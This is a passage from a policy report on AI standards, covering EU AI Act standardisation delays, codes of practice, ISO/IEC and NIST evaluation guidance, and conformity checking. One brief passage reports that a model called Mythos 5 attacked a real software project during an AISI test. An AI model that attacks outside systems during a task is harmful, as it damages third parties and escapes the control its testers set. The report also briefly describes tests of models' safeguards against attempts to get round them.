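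The largest gap is in accuracy and robustness. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards authorities, names 17 of the 35 documents that JTC 21 was working on in July 2026, and none of the 17 covers accuracy and robustness in general. The closest is a draft on evaluating computer vision, which might help the X-ray company but would be no use for screening CVs. A general draft may be among the other 18, but buyers still have nothing that explains what the Act's "appropriate level of accuracy" means for a particular product.

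General standards may never answer that question. A sensible threshold for finding tumours depends on the disease, the patients and what doctors do with the result, so it belongs in a standard for that kind of product. The drafts in JTC 21 can still be useful by making companies disclose their thresholds to the authorities and test against them properly, but they do not give the public a common level of safety or fairness.

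### Why the standards are late

The May 2023 request gave the standards bodies until April 2025, less than two years for work that takes six on average, according to a CEN-CENELEC presentation published by the Council of the EU. They missed that deadline, and the revised request of 2025 moved it to August 2026, when the main rules for high-risk systems were due to apply. In the same presentation, CEN-CENELEC projected delivery in the second half of 2026, so companies would have had little or no time to use the standards before they had to comply.

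The work was also harder than writing a typical product standard, partly because drafting began while the Act was still under negotiation. Engineers who know how to specify the strength of a helmet also had to deal with discrimination, privacy and other fundamental rights, with few earlier standards to build on.

In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC took exceptional measures to speed up work on the standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains that a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The wider working groups would then receive the texts for information and final comments. If the public enquiry went well, a standard could skip the formal vote, and JTC 21 would deal with any comments in the next version.

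These measures weaken consensus, which is the main reason to trust a standard written by private organisations. Working groups have less control over a text when they see it near the end, and a fault pointed out during the enquiry could remain in the published version. If the Commission then cited that version, companies could claim a presumption of conformity for following a clause that the committee already knew was wrong. Smaller organisations would suffer most, since they rely on the later stages to catch problems from meetings they could not attend.

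CEN and CENELEC reply that the measures are temporary, that they consulted the organisations that represent consumers, workers and small businesses, and that the enquiry remains open to everyone. As another safeguard, the Commission assesses the standards and can refuse to cite a bad one. These are reasonable answers, though the Commission has been pressing for faster delivery and may be reluctant to send a late standard back for revision.

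The measures missed their target of having the standards ready by the end of 2026. The iTeh standards catalogue lists 12 January 2027 as the forecast publication date for the cybersecurity standard, and the draft standard on bias reached public comment only in October 2026.

By then the EU had changed the law. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, cites the late standards among the reasons complying with the Act had become more burdensome than expected, along with delays in setting up national authorities and arrangements for assessing products. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the main high-risk rules would have started to apply.

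The rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act, including hiring, credit and education, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, a delay of 16 months, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, a year later than before. The first date therefore applies to the CV company, and the second applies to the X-ray company because its software is a medical device.

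The same regulation removes one obstacle to testing for bias. A company can't compare how its software treats ethnic groups unless it knows which group each person belongs to, and EU privacy law tightly restricts the use of such data. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems process this data to find and correct bias, in exceptional cases and with safeguards. The new regulation extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to the providers and users of other AI systems.

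The new dates may still leave little time to apply the standards. EN 18286 took about nine months from enquiry to adoption and another three to reach the Official Journal. At that pace, the bias standard would be cited there around October 2027, leaving the CV company about two months to apply it. The risk management and cybersecurity standards, which went to enquiry in May 2026, would be cited in spring 2027. These estimates are based on a single standard, and later ones could move faster if they skip the formal vote or slower if they attract more objections.

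The postponement was defensible because, without standards, each provider would have had to work out alone what "appropriate" means, which would have been hardest for start-ups. But the Act's duties never depended on the standards, and job applicants screened by CV software will wait 16 months longer for protection. The decision also sets an awkward precedent, because some companies that help write the standards could benefit from another delay.

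### A code for general-purpose models

The standards in progress cover high-risk systems, so they do not apply directly to general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. The EU uses a Code of Practice for these models instead. Independent experts drafted it with contributions from developers, researchers and campaign groups. The Commission's AI Office organised the drafting, and the Commission has endorsed the code. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025.

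The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk". A developer that signs has to identify serious risks, evaluate its models and report to the AI Office. These risks include loss of human control, cyberattacks, and help with chemical or biological weapons. The developer also has to define measurable levels of risk and explain when it would consider a model too dangerous to release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, while Meta refused.

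Signing the Code is voluntary. A developer can use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act, which should simplify its dealings with the AI Office. But the developer gets no presumption of conformity, which the European Commission says is an advantage of standards over codes. EU law attaches that presumption to standards that have gone through a standardisation request, a public enquiry by the national standards bodies and citation as a harmonised standard, and the Code went through none of these steps. The AI Office could therefore accept that a developer had followed the Code and still require it to do more.

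This weaker legal status has some advantages for models that change every few months. The experts produced the Code in about a year, far faster than JTC 21 finished its first standard, and the AI Office can update it without waiting for national bodies to vote. A presumption would also be risky while tests of advanced models are so unreliable, because the regulator would bear the burden of proof when the developer holds most of the evidence. But like the high-risk drafts, the Code leaves a gap by letting developers set their own limits.

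### Who writes the standards

The people who write the standards have power because they help determine what counts as compliance. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that companies and consultancies supplied more than half of JTC 21's members. It later complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. The group wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations and the minutes of meetings, make consultants disclose their clients, and ensure a better balance of interests.

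In its reply, the Commission pointed to a survey, launched by a JTC 21 task group in March 2025, in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of the experts. This seems to contradict the Observatory's count, perhaps mainly because the two classified consultants differently. If the survey counted self-employed consultants as independent and the Observatory counted them as business representatives, the Observatory could find a business majority where the survey did not. Outsiders cannot check this, because the survey results are on an internal platform and the Commission holds no official figures on affiliation.

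A head count is also a poor measure of who shapes the text. Drafting takes years of meetings, and a large technology company can pay several employees to attend them. For work on standards of all kinds, the EU gives an average of €366,000 a year to the trade union confederation and €1.37 million to the European consumer group for standards. Such organisations still have some influence. The union confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness, and an association for small businesses convenes the working group that wrote EN 18286 and also handles risk management.

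The Commission defends industry's large role by arguing that turning legal duties into technical requirements takes people who know how AI systems work, many of whom are employed by the companies that build them. Those companies will also be the main users of the standards. The Observatory wanted rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Applying such a rule to JTC 21 would exclude anyone from a company that provides AI systems, and the committee would lose much of its expertise.

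This argument is convincing for technical methods, such as how to simulate an attack that corrupts training data. It is weaker for value judgements, such as how much unfairness is tolerable, because engineers have no special authority over them. In the drafts so far, the committee has mostly left these judgements to each provider. That choice suits companies, whatever the reasons for it, and it deserves as much public argument as a proposed threshold would. The Observatory's demand for disclosure is easier to meet than its demand for balance, because the public could know whom an expert works for without anyone leaving the committee.

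CEN and CENELEC's rules forbid participants from sharing working documents outside the organisations involved, or from revealing without permission who said what in meetings. The Commission considers the standards bodies private organisations that decide their own procedures. It argued that releasing the preparatory documents would harm the bodies' commercial interests, since they earn money by selling standards.

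### Public access and the Ombudsman's decision

In March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects. Two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had asked the Commission for copies of such standards, mostly on toy safety, and the Commission had refused. The Court found that an overriding public interest justified disclosing them, because people should be able to read the rules that bind companies or protect consumers without having to buy them.

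Now that the Commission has cited EN 18286, anyone can rely on the ruling to ask the Commission for a copy. The Commission maintains that drafts, minutes and agendas are different, because a standard has no legal effect before it is cited. In a letter of April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman points out that the Court did not decide whether the public interest might also require access to documents from the drafting process.

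The 2016 judgment in James Elliott Construction made the Commission responsible for monitoring the standards bodies in detail. Before the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened the inquiry in September 2025, the Commission told the Observatory that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* called this position difficult to reconcile with the case law. In a later reply, the Commission accepted a duty to monitor the process and check the final text, but insisted that the standards bodies were responsible for the technical content.

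The Ombudsman decided the case on 25 November 2026 and announced the result two days later. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that she found no maladministration. In her view, the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, would review the substance of their work before accepting it, and was trying to involve civil society more. She also suggested ways to increase transparency, and in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) she called on the Commission to act on the organisations that write the standards.

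The decision supports the Commission's procedures more than it supports the secrecy. The Ombudsman's suggestions do not bind the Commission, which has limited power to change the rules of private bodies. But the Commission has some leverage, because it issues the requests, funds part of the work and decides which standards gain legal effect. It could, for example, require experts' affiliations to be published as a condition of its next request. Until something like that happens, the public enquiry will remain most people's main chance to see what the committee has written and object to it.

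## What do international bodies and the United States add?

International committees have written standards for managing AI that companies in any country can follow, and a network of government institutes has compared how its members test the same models. The United States has added guidance on benchmarks and the statistics behind them, along with a voluntary safety accord that six companies signed in September 2026. None of this work sets a level of safety that an AI system must reach, but it helps make results from different laboratories comparable, which they must be before one country can sensibly accept another's tests.

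### Standards from ISO and IEC

SC 42, the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, works by consensus among countries. National standards bodies such as BSI send experts to the working groups that write the drafts. Each participating country has one vote, and a draft normally passes if two-thirds of these countries approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. China and the United States both take part, so a text has to be acceptable to countries with very different ideas about AI. That probably helps explain why the committee has agreed on procedures more easily than on levels of performance.

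Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in 2023. An organisation that follows it has to set objectives for its use of AI, assess the risks, assign responsibility, keep records, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data quality and information for users. The organisation decides which controls it needs and explains its choices in a "statement of applicability".

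A certificate shows that an auditor found a management system in place, within a stated scope, at the time of the audit. For the X-ray company, the scope might be one office or one product line, so the hospital needs to check it. A supplier that aims to find 80% of cancers can obtain the same certificate as a rival that aims for 95%, as long as both manage their AI as the standard requires. The international rules for certification bodies therefore bar companies from putting a management-system mark on a product or its packaging, where customers might mistake it for a judgment of the product.

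Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate to ISO/IEC 42001. In July 2026, its Mythos 5 model attacked a real software project during one of AISI's tests. This does not mean the auditor made a mistake, because the certificate covers how the company manages its AI, not how a later model will behave. A management system is also meant to help a company investigate such incidents and publish the results, as Anthropic did.

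Other SC 42 standards deal more directly with the product. ISO/IEC 42005, from 2025, gives guidance on assessing how an AI system could affect individuals, groups and society, including through foreseeable misuse. It sets no requirements, so a company can't fail it. ISO/IEC 25059, from 2023, extends an older software quality model to AI and lists characteristics to evaluate, such as robustness, transparency and whether an operator can step in to prevent harm. A hospital could use the list when writing a contract, but it would have to choose a metric and an acceptable result for each characteristic.

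The European Commission did not accept ISO/IEC 42001 as support for the AI Act, mainly because the two define risk differently. ISO's management standards define risk as the "effect of uncertainty", usually on the organisation's own objectives. The Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and is concerned with people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A CV-screening company could conclude that wrongly rejecting a few hundred applicants poses little risk to its business, since few of them would ever find out, but the Act requires it to count the harm to the applicants.

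ISO/IEC 42001 requires companies to assess effects on people and society, so it partly overlaps with the EU AI Act. But a company can leave out the standard's controls if it justifies the omission, which it cannot do with a legal duty. CEN and CENELEC wrote a separate standard, EN 18286, to fit the Act.

International standards are also a poor fit for the most advanced models. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares them with leading developers' own frameworks, which state what dangerous abilities the developers test for and what they will do if a model has one. These frameworks have concrete thresholds, but often don't explain why the developer chose them or how a test result translates into the likelihood and severity of harm. The standards set out how to justify such criteria, but they are abstract and change too slowly for this technology. Ziosi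 and colleagues recommend combining the two. This would at least force developers to defend their thresholds in terms that engineers in other industries would recognise.

### Three joint tests

Governments set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new focus to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. NIST's account of the network also mentions reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence.

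The members have used their joint tests mainly to compare methods, not to rank models. In the first test, in November 2024, the British, American and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They looked at its academic knowledge, its ability in several languages, and whether it invented facts when answering from a given text. Small differences in method, and in how testers tuned the model to improve its performance, could change the results.

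The second exercise, in February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Singapore, Japan and the UK led the exercise. Participants gave two models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including English, French, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and attempts to get round the models' safeguards. Both a language model and people graded the answers.

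Both the safeguards and the automatic grader were more reliable in some languages than in others. The participants concluded that literal translation was not enough, because a request may need different details to make sense in another culture.

An overall average can hide a failure of this kind. If a model gives harmful answers to 1% of dangerous requests in nine languages and to 11% in a tenth, the average across equal numbers of requests is only 2%. But testing each language properly requires many more tests. By the 3/n rule, showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tests with no failures in one language, and 30,000 in ten.

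The third exercise, in 2025, covered AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats as the subjects tested. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025).

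Results for agents are harder to compare because an agent works through many steps in a simulated environment, and faults in the environment accumulate. Suppose a task takes 50 steps, a faulty tool makes 1% of steps fail, and one failed step ruins the task. An agent that made no mistakes of its own would still complete only about 60% of its runs. Singapore and South Korea designed a 2026 exercise on data leaks with such problems in mind. They agreed on the agent's main features and the scoring, but each built its own environment to see whether using different environments affected the findings.

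The published participant lists for the second and third exercises do not include the United States. This limits what the exercises can achieve, because most of the leading developers are American and an agreed method is most useful if their government uses it.

### The network's guidance

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is advice for independent evaluators who run existing benchmarks. It sets out the work in order:

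1. Decide what the evaluation is for, define the ability to be measured, and state what the definition leaves out.
2. Survey the available benchmarks, read some of the questions, and check whether the best models already score near the maximum or may have seen the answers.
3. Write a protocol that fixes the questions, the wording of prompts, the model's settings and the scoring.
4. Adjust the prompts if the aim is to find the most a model can do, and record each change and its effect.
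5. Run the evaluation, keep logs, and look for bugs.

The guidance is most useful in explaining what it means to give two models "the same test". Evaluators should always grade answers with the same criteria and the same grader, but whether they should also use identical prompts depends on the purpose. They should use the same wording to compare how two chatbots would respond to the same customer, but adapt the prompt to each model to find the most it could do for an attacker, since a prompt that suits one model may make the other look weaker than it is.

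Evaluators increasingly use a language model as the grader, which makes large tests affordable. The network advises checking the model's grades against human judgements on a representative sample. It also warns that automation makes evaluators more likely to measure what a machine can easily score, even if they wanted to measure something else.

The evaluator's client still makes some choices. The guidance gives the example of hiring software, where one business may want to avoid missing strong candidates and another may want to filter out weak ones, so they would need different metrics for the same tool.

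The document's omissions matter at least as much to a regulator as its contents. It does not cover red teaming, agents, studies of how likely a model is to misbehave, or the interpretation of results. An evaluator could follow every step and accurately report what a model can do on a benchmark without learning how it behaves when it has internet access. Mythos 5's behavior in AISI's tests falls almost entirely outside the document's scope.

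At their San Diego meeting in December 2025, members of the network did not agree on how flexible a template for evaluation reports should be or how to test whole AI systems as opposed to the models inside them, according to UK AISI. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a proposal from the Canadian institute that evaluators publish their aims and methods but withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or bypass safeguards. The French institute suggests that evaluators first identify which decision a test will inform and what result would change it. The network plans to turn to AI agents next.

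### American guidance on measurement

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is the starting point for most American work. It has four functions, in which a company assigns responsibility (govern), works out how people will use a system and whom it could affect (map), tests and tracks the risks (measure), and decides what to do about them (manage). NIST deliberately did not prescribe how much risk is tolerable.

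On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "AI" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). NIST's AI centre, CAISI, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's general page on AI is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), but it still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name. Elsewhere, "superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than any person, so foreign readers could easily mistake a federal document about ordinary AI for one about such a system.

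NIST published a draft of its guidance on benchmarks, AI 800-2, in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* divides the practices into three parts: defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The first two parts closely resemble the network's document, which builds on the draft. The third covers material that the network left out.

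A companion publication, NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on a fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Evaluators often report one figure without saying which accuracy it measures.

In an invented example, a model takes a benchmark of 200 questions. It always solves 120 of them, never solves 40, and solves the remaining 40 half the time, so its true score on the benchmark is 70%. Running every question more than once reduces the chance variation in the model's answers, but not the variation that comes from which 200 questions the benchmark's creators chose.

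| Runs per question | 95% margin for these 200 questions | 95% margin for similar questions in general |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±3.1 points | ±6.4 points |
| 10 | ±1.0 point | ±5.6 points |
| 100 | ±0.3 points | ±5.6 points |

A rival that scored 73% over ten runs would almost certainly be better at these 200 questions, but might be no better at new ones, which a buyer usually cares about. To predict performance on new questions, the evaluator should spend any extra money on more questions instead of more runs.

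NIST analysed the results of 22 advanced models on three benchmarks and found that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. Its method also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. Some of the models averaged about 83% on both a set of questions about simple tables and a set about logical arguments, but their results on each table question were more consistent from one attempt to the next. The averages do not show this difference, which matters to someone who asks each question only once. The method, a type of regression, gives narrower margins of error than simple averages but relies on more assumptions about the data.

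NIST now also holds its own test data. In July 2026 it launched the AI Technology Evaluation, which grades models on exclusive data, according to Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026). PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the programme keeps the data hidden from models before testing and will begin with models that process both images and text.

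The White House took secrecy much further with its framework for evaluating frontier models, which it reviewed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others in the summer of 2026 but did not publish. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports complaints from smaller developers and a warning from critics that the government may be deciding who gets a head start. There are far fewer good reasons to hide the rules for judging answers than to hide the test questions. Companies that haven't seen the framework can't prepare for the assessment, and independent laboratories can't repeat it.

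It is also unclear how well American standards work once they exist. GovCIO's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards* describes the proposal in Lane's report for NIST to write a "theory of change" for each standard, explaining how it is supposed to lead to results such as more innovation or less harm. Researchers can then check that explanation against what happens.

### Measuring what people can do with AI

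On 24 November 2026, CAISSI published a draft of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which gives guidance on evaluating uplift, the extra ability that people gain from using AI. The draft is open for comment until 22 February 2027. It is an American addition to the network's guidance, which excludes uplift studies.

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe human uplift studies as measuring how AI affects people's performance relative to a status quo, usually in a randomised controlled trial. One group attempts a task with the AI and another with ordinary resources such as a search engine. The uplift is the difference between their success rates. This is closer to what governments want to know about misuse than a benchmark is, because a model that answers every question about viruses correctly adds little danger if people can do just as well without it.

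Such trials are slow, and the developer may have released a better model by the time one finishes. They also need many participants. If 20 of 100 people succeed with the AI and 10 of 100 succeed without it, the estimated uplift is 10 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from just above zero to almost 20. Halving the width of that interval would take four times as many people. Researchers studying biological weapons also have to use a harmless substitute for the real task, which brings back the problem of construct validity.

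### The White House accord and a possible standards body

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have:

- internal controls that monitor what the models can do and how they behave, including whether they hack other systems
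- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The accord creates no new legal requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and left open the possibility of later laws. Anthropic's chief executive told reporters the accord was only "a start", according to Basu.

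Like ISO/IEC 42001, the accord is about process. An auditor could confirm that a company has all four layers, but the accord sets no threshold for deciding whether a model is safe enough. Requiring an outside evaluator is still an advance on the usual practice of letting each developer decide whether to have one. The value of this requirement will depend on who chooses the evaluator, what the evaluator can see, and whether anyone outside the company can read the result.

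Three of the signatories, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, were already planning a body to write the standards. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) credits the idea to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who proposed modeling the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. In late September, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) cited reports that the body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies hoped to launch it by early 2027.

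The comparison with FINRA makes the plan look stronger than it is. American brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA by law. FINRA can fine or bar them from the industry, and a federal regulator approves its rules. The companies had also wanted federal oversight for their own body, but Stan reports that this effort stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. Nobody has said what powers the new body would have over members that break its rules or developers that never join.

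In October, Trump announced a government AI task force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Its head, Jay Clayton, once ran the regulator that supervises FINRA. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, predicts that Clayton will implicitly permit the companies to regulate themselves. He thinks this could work, but not if six companies define safety, choose what to measure and judge their own results. He wants hospitals, banks, government laboratories and public-interest groups to join, and he wants a forum where allies such as AISI can comment.

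Developers know more than anyone else about how their models fail and could probably agree on a test method faster than SC 42, so there is good reason to let them draft methods. The case for letting them set thresholds is weak, because a strict limit would delay their own products.

### Could one test serve several markets?

*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (Tiedrich, 2026) is a guest article on the OECD's website by a law and technology specialist, and does not necessarily represent the OECD's views. The "gap" is the difference between what tests predict and how AI performs in real use. Tiedrich finds growing agreement that it needs closing, even among governments that regulate AI very differently. In support of a roadmap, she argues that reliable evaluations would increase trust and security, give policymakers better evidence, and possibly lower the cost of operating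 AI. She thinks countries might still differ on whether to make mature evaluations compulsory. The same test could then have different legal consequences in different countries.

Trade law encourages this kind of sharing. Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, governments must base technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim such as protecting health. They must also accept other countries' test results whenever possible, but only if they are satisfied that the foreign procedures give equivalent assurance. The EU can therefore argue that ISO/IEC 42001 is inappropriate for protecting fundamental rights, though another country could dispute that.

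Only some international documents have this status. In a 2012 dispute over tuna labels, the organisation's appeal judges held that a body writing international standards must be open to the relevant bodies of all member countries. The institutes' network has ten members, and three companies would create the planned American authority, so the methods of either would probably have to go through a body such as ISO to carry weight in trade law. The agreement applies to goods, and it is unclear how far it covers an AI model used over the internet, which looks more like a service.

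Countries can go further by signing mutual recognition agreements. In the most common type, each side keeps its own requirements but lets approved laboratories in the other country test against them. For example, a British laboratory would check X-ray software against the EU's rules, and the EU would accept its report. The supplier would not have to send the product abroad for testing, but would still have to meet both sets of rules.

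The AI Act lets bodies outside the EU carry out its official third-party assessments only if their country has an agreement with the EU. The 2020 UK-EU trade deal contains no such general agreement, so unless the two sides add one, a British supplier whose product needs such an assessment must use an EU-recognised body. Even a signed agreement may not work. The EU and the United States signed one in 1998 that covered medical devices, but that part never came fully into operation, partly because regulators did not gain enough confidence in the other side's assessors.

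Even laboratories that trust one another may need different tests. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* argues that an evaluation has to fit a system's setting, purpose and users. A chatbot that handles medical questions safely in English may not do so in Kiswahili. Legal duties also differ. For example, the draft European standard on bias and the American hiring guidelines do not cover the same groups.

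The most practical solution is to share the measurements and let each country decide whether they are good enough. Suppose a laboratory finds that the X-ray software detects 93% of cancers, with a 95% interval from 91% to 95%. A country that requires 90% could approve it, and one that requires 94% could ask for more evidence, without either repeating the test. The laboratory would have to publish results for each group of patients and type of scanner, as well as the average, so that regulators could check the results most relevant to their own hospitals. If none of the images came from patients or scanners similar to a country's own, that country would need to test again.

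Sharing tests between countries would be easiest for properties that vary little from one country to another. An attack that extracts confidential data from a model in Seoul will probably work in London too, so both governments could reasonably rely on one set of security tests. Hiring software would be much harder because applicants, job markets and anti-discrimination laws differ, and a shared report would have to include every group that any of the countries protects.

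## Who checks that a system meets a standard, and how reliable is the check?

A country that accepts a foreign laboratory's report on X-ray software has to trust the laboratory as well as the test. The developer, a private auditor, a certification body or a government could do the check instead. Evidence from hiring software, breast implants and factory pollution suggests that a check is much less reliable when the company being checked chooses and pays the checker and controls what the checker sees.

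### Four arrangements

| Checker | Who pays | What the checker can see | What the checker signs | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | Everything the company has | A declaration that the system complies | The developer |
| A private auditor | Usually the developer or the organisation using the system | Whatever the contract allows | A report to the client | The client for the system; the auditor mainly to the client |
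| An accredited certification body | The company that wants the certificate | Records, staff and sites within the certificate's scope | A certificate | The company for its product; the certifier for careless work, though outsiders may find it hard to claim |
| A government tester | Mostly taxpayers | What the law requires or the developer volunteers | Findings, or an approval if it is a regulator | The developer; suing the public body is usually difficult |

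A developer that checks its own system runs the tests, compiles the evidence and signs a declaration that the system meets the standard before selling it. The developer knows the system better than any outsider, but it also has a financial interest in the system passing. The signed declaration still has some value, because a regulator or customer can take action against the developer if it is false.

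A private auditor agrees on the scope with the client, examines what the client provides and writes a report. The contract usually determines whether anyone else can read it, and even METR's published review of Anthropic's risk report was subject to the company's veto. People who rely on a careless report may have no claim against the auditor. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), Britain's highest court held that the auditors of a company's accounts generally owed no duty of care to investors who relied on those accounts when buying shares. A job applicant harmed by a poor bias audit might face the same difficulty.

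A certification body works to a published standard, and an accreditation body such as UKAS checks its competence. To certify a management system, the certification body's auditors review the company's documents, visit the company, interview staff and sample records. Someone who was not on the audit team then decides whether to issue the certificate. The auditors normally return every year, and the company has to renew the certificate every three years.

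A government tester such as AISI has no client to please, but it sees only what developers choose to share, and its findings do not count as approval. Regulators can have much stronger powers. Under the EU's AI Act, national authorities can demand a high-risk system's documentation and data sets, and can also demand its source code if those are not enough to judge whether the system complies.

### Which systems need an outside check in the EU

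The AI Act lets a company that makes CV-screening software check its own compliance, through a route called internal control. The company confirms that its quality system meets Article 17, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and checks that its design process and monitoring after sale match that documentation. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. No outsider has to look at the evidence before the software goes on sale. The same route covers most other listed high-risk uses, including credit scoring and exam marking.

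Some systems must be assessed by a notified body, a third-party organisation that a national government has designated to carry out official EU assessments. Most diagnostic software already needs one under medical-device law, so the X-ray company's notified body would check the AI requirements in the same assessment. Developers of certain biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, can choose internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering the Act's requirements. If most of those standards are still missing when the rules start to apply in December 2027, these developers will have to use a notified body. For biometric systems meant for the police or immigration services, a public authority does the assessment instead.

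A notified body gets better access to the biometric systems it assesses than most private auditors could negotiate. It can examine the training and test data, run its own tests if the developer's are unsatisfactory and, as a last resort, inspect the trained model. But the developer chooses and pays the notified body.

EU legislators limited third-party assessment partly because few certifiers had experience of these kinds of risk. That was a sensible reason not to require thousands of assessments, but the limit leaves national authorities as the main outside check on hiring and credit software, and they will usually examine a system after it has started making decisions about people.

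### What ISO/IEC 42006 requires of certifiers

A certificate to ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard for AI, is only as reliable as the body that issues it. ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), adds AI-specific rules to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for management-system certifiers. Accreditation bodies can use it to decide which certifiers are competent.

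The final draft from ISO/IEC barred certifiers from selling clients advice on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, and from carrying out clients' internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection" or "assessment". An auditor could point out a weakness but could not recommend a specific fix, because the certifier would later have to judge its own advice.

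The draft also required certifiers to have knowledge of AI methods, the relevant law and the client's line of business. Few individuals have all of this knowledge, so a certifier could meet the requirement with a team. An annex based the length of an audit on factors including how many people work on the client's AI, which makes it harder for a certifier to win business by offering an unrealistically quick audit. Certifiers also needed insurance or similar cover, in proportion to their clients' turnover, for damage caused by failures in their certification work, but not for faults in the client's product. The published edition still has clauses on conflicts of interest, competence, audit time and liability.

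These rules deal with the most obvious conflicts of interest but not the largest, which is that the client pays the certifier. ISO/IEC 17021-1 itself lists this payment as a potential threat to impartiality. A certifier that fails too many clients may lose business to a more lenient competitor, and its accreditation body will see only a sample of its work.

### The breast implants that passed

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants that carried the CE mark. For years it filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. About 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants.

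PIP's notified body was TÜV Rheinland, the German testing company. According to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment. It never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined. PIP's staff hid the evidence before the visits. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, when they went to the factory after reports that the implants were rupturing unusually often.

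A German patient argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not buying enough approved gel. The Court held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, although it had to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might not comply. PIP did deceive TÜV Rheinland, as TÜV Rheinland has maintained, but a check that works only on honest companies does little to protect patients. After years of conflicting rulings, a Paris appeal court found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

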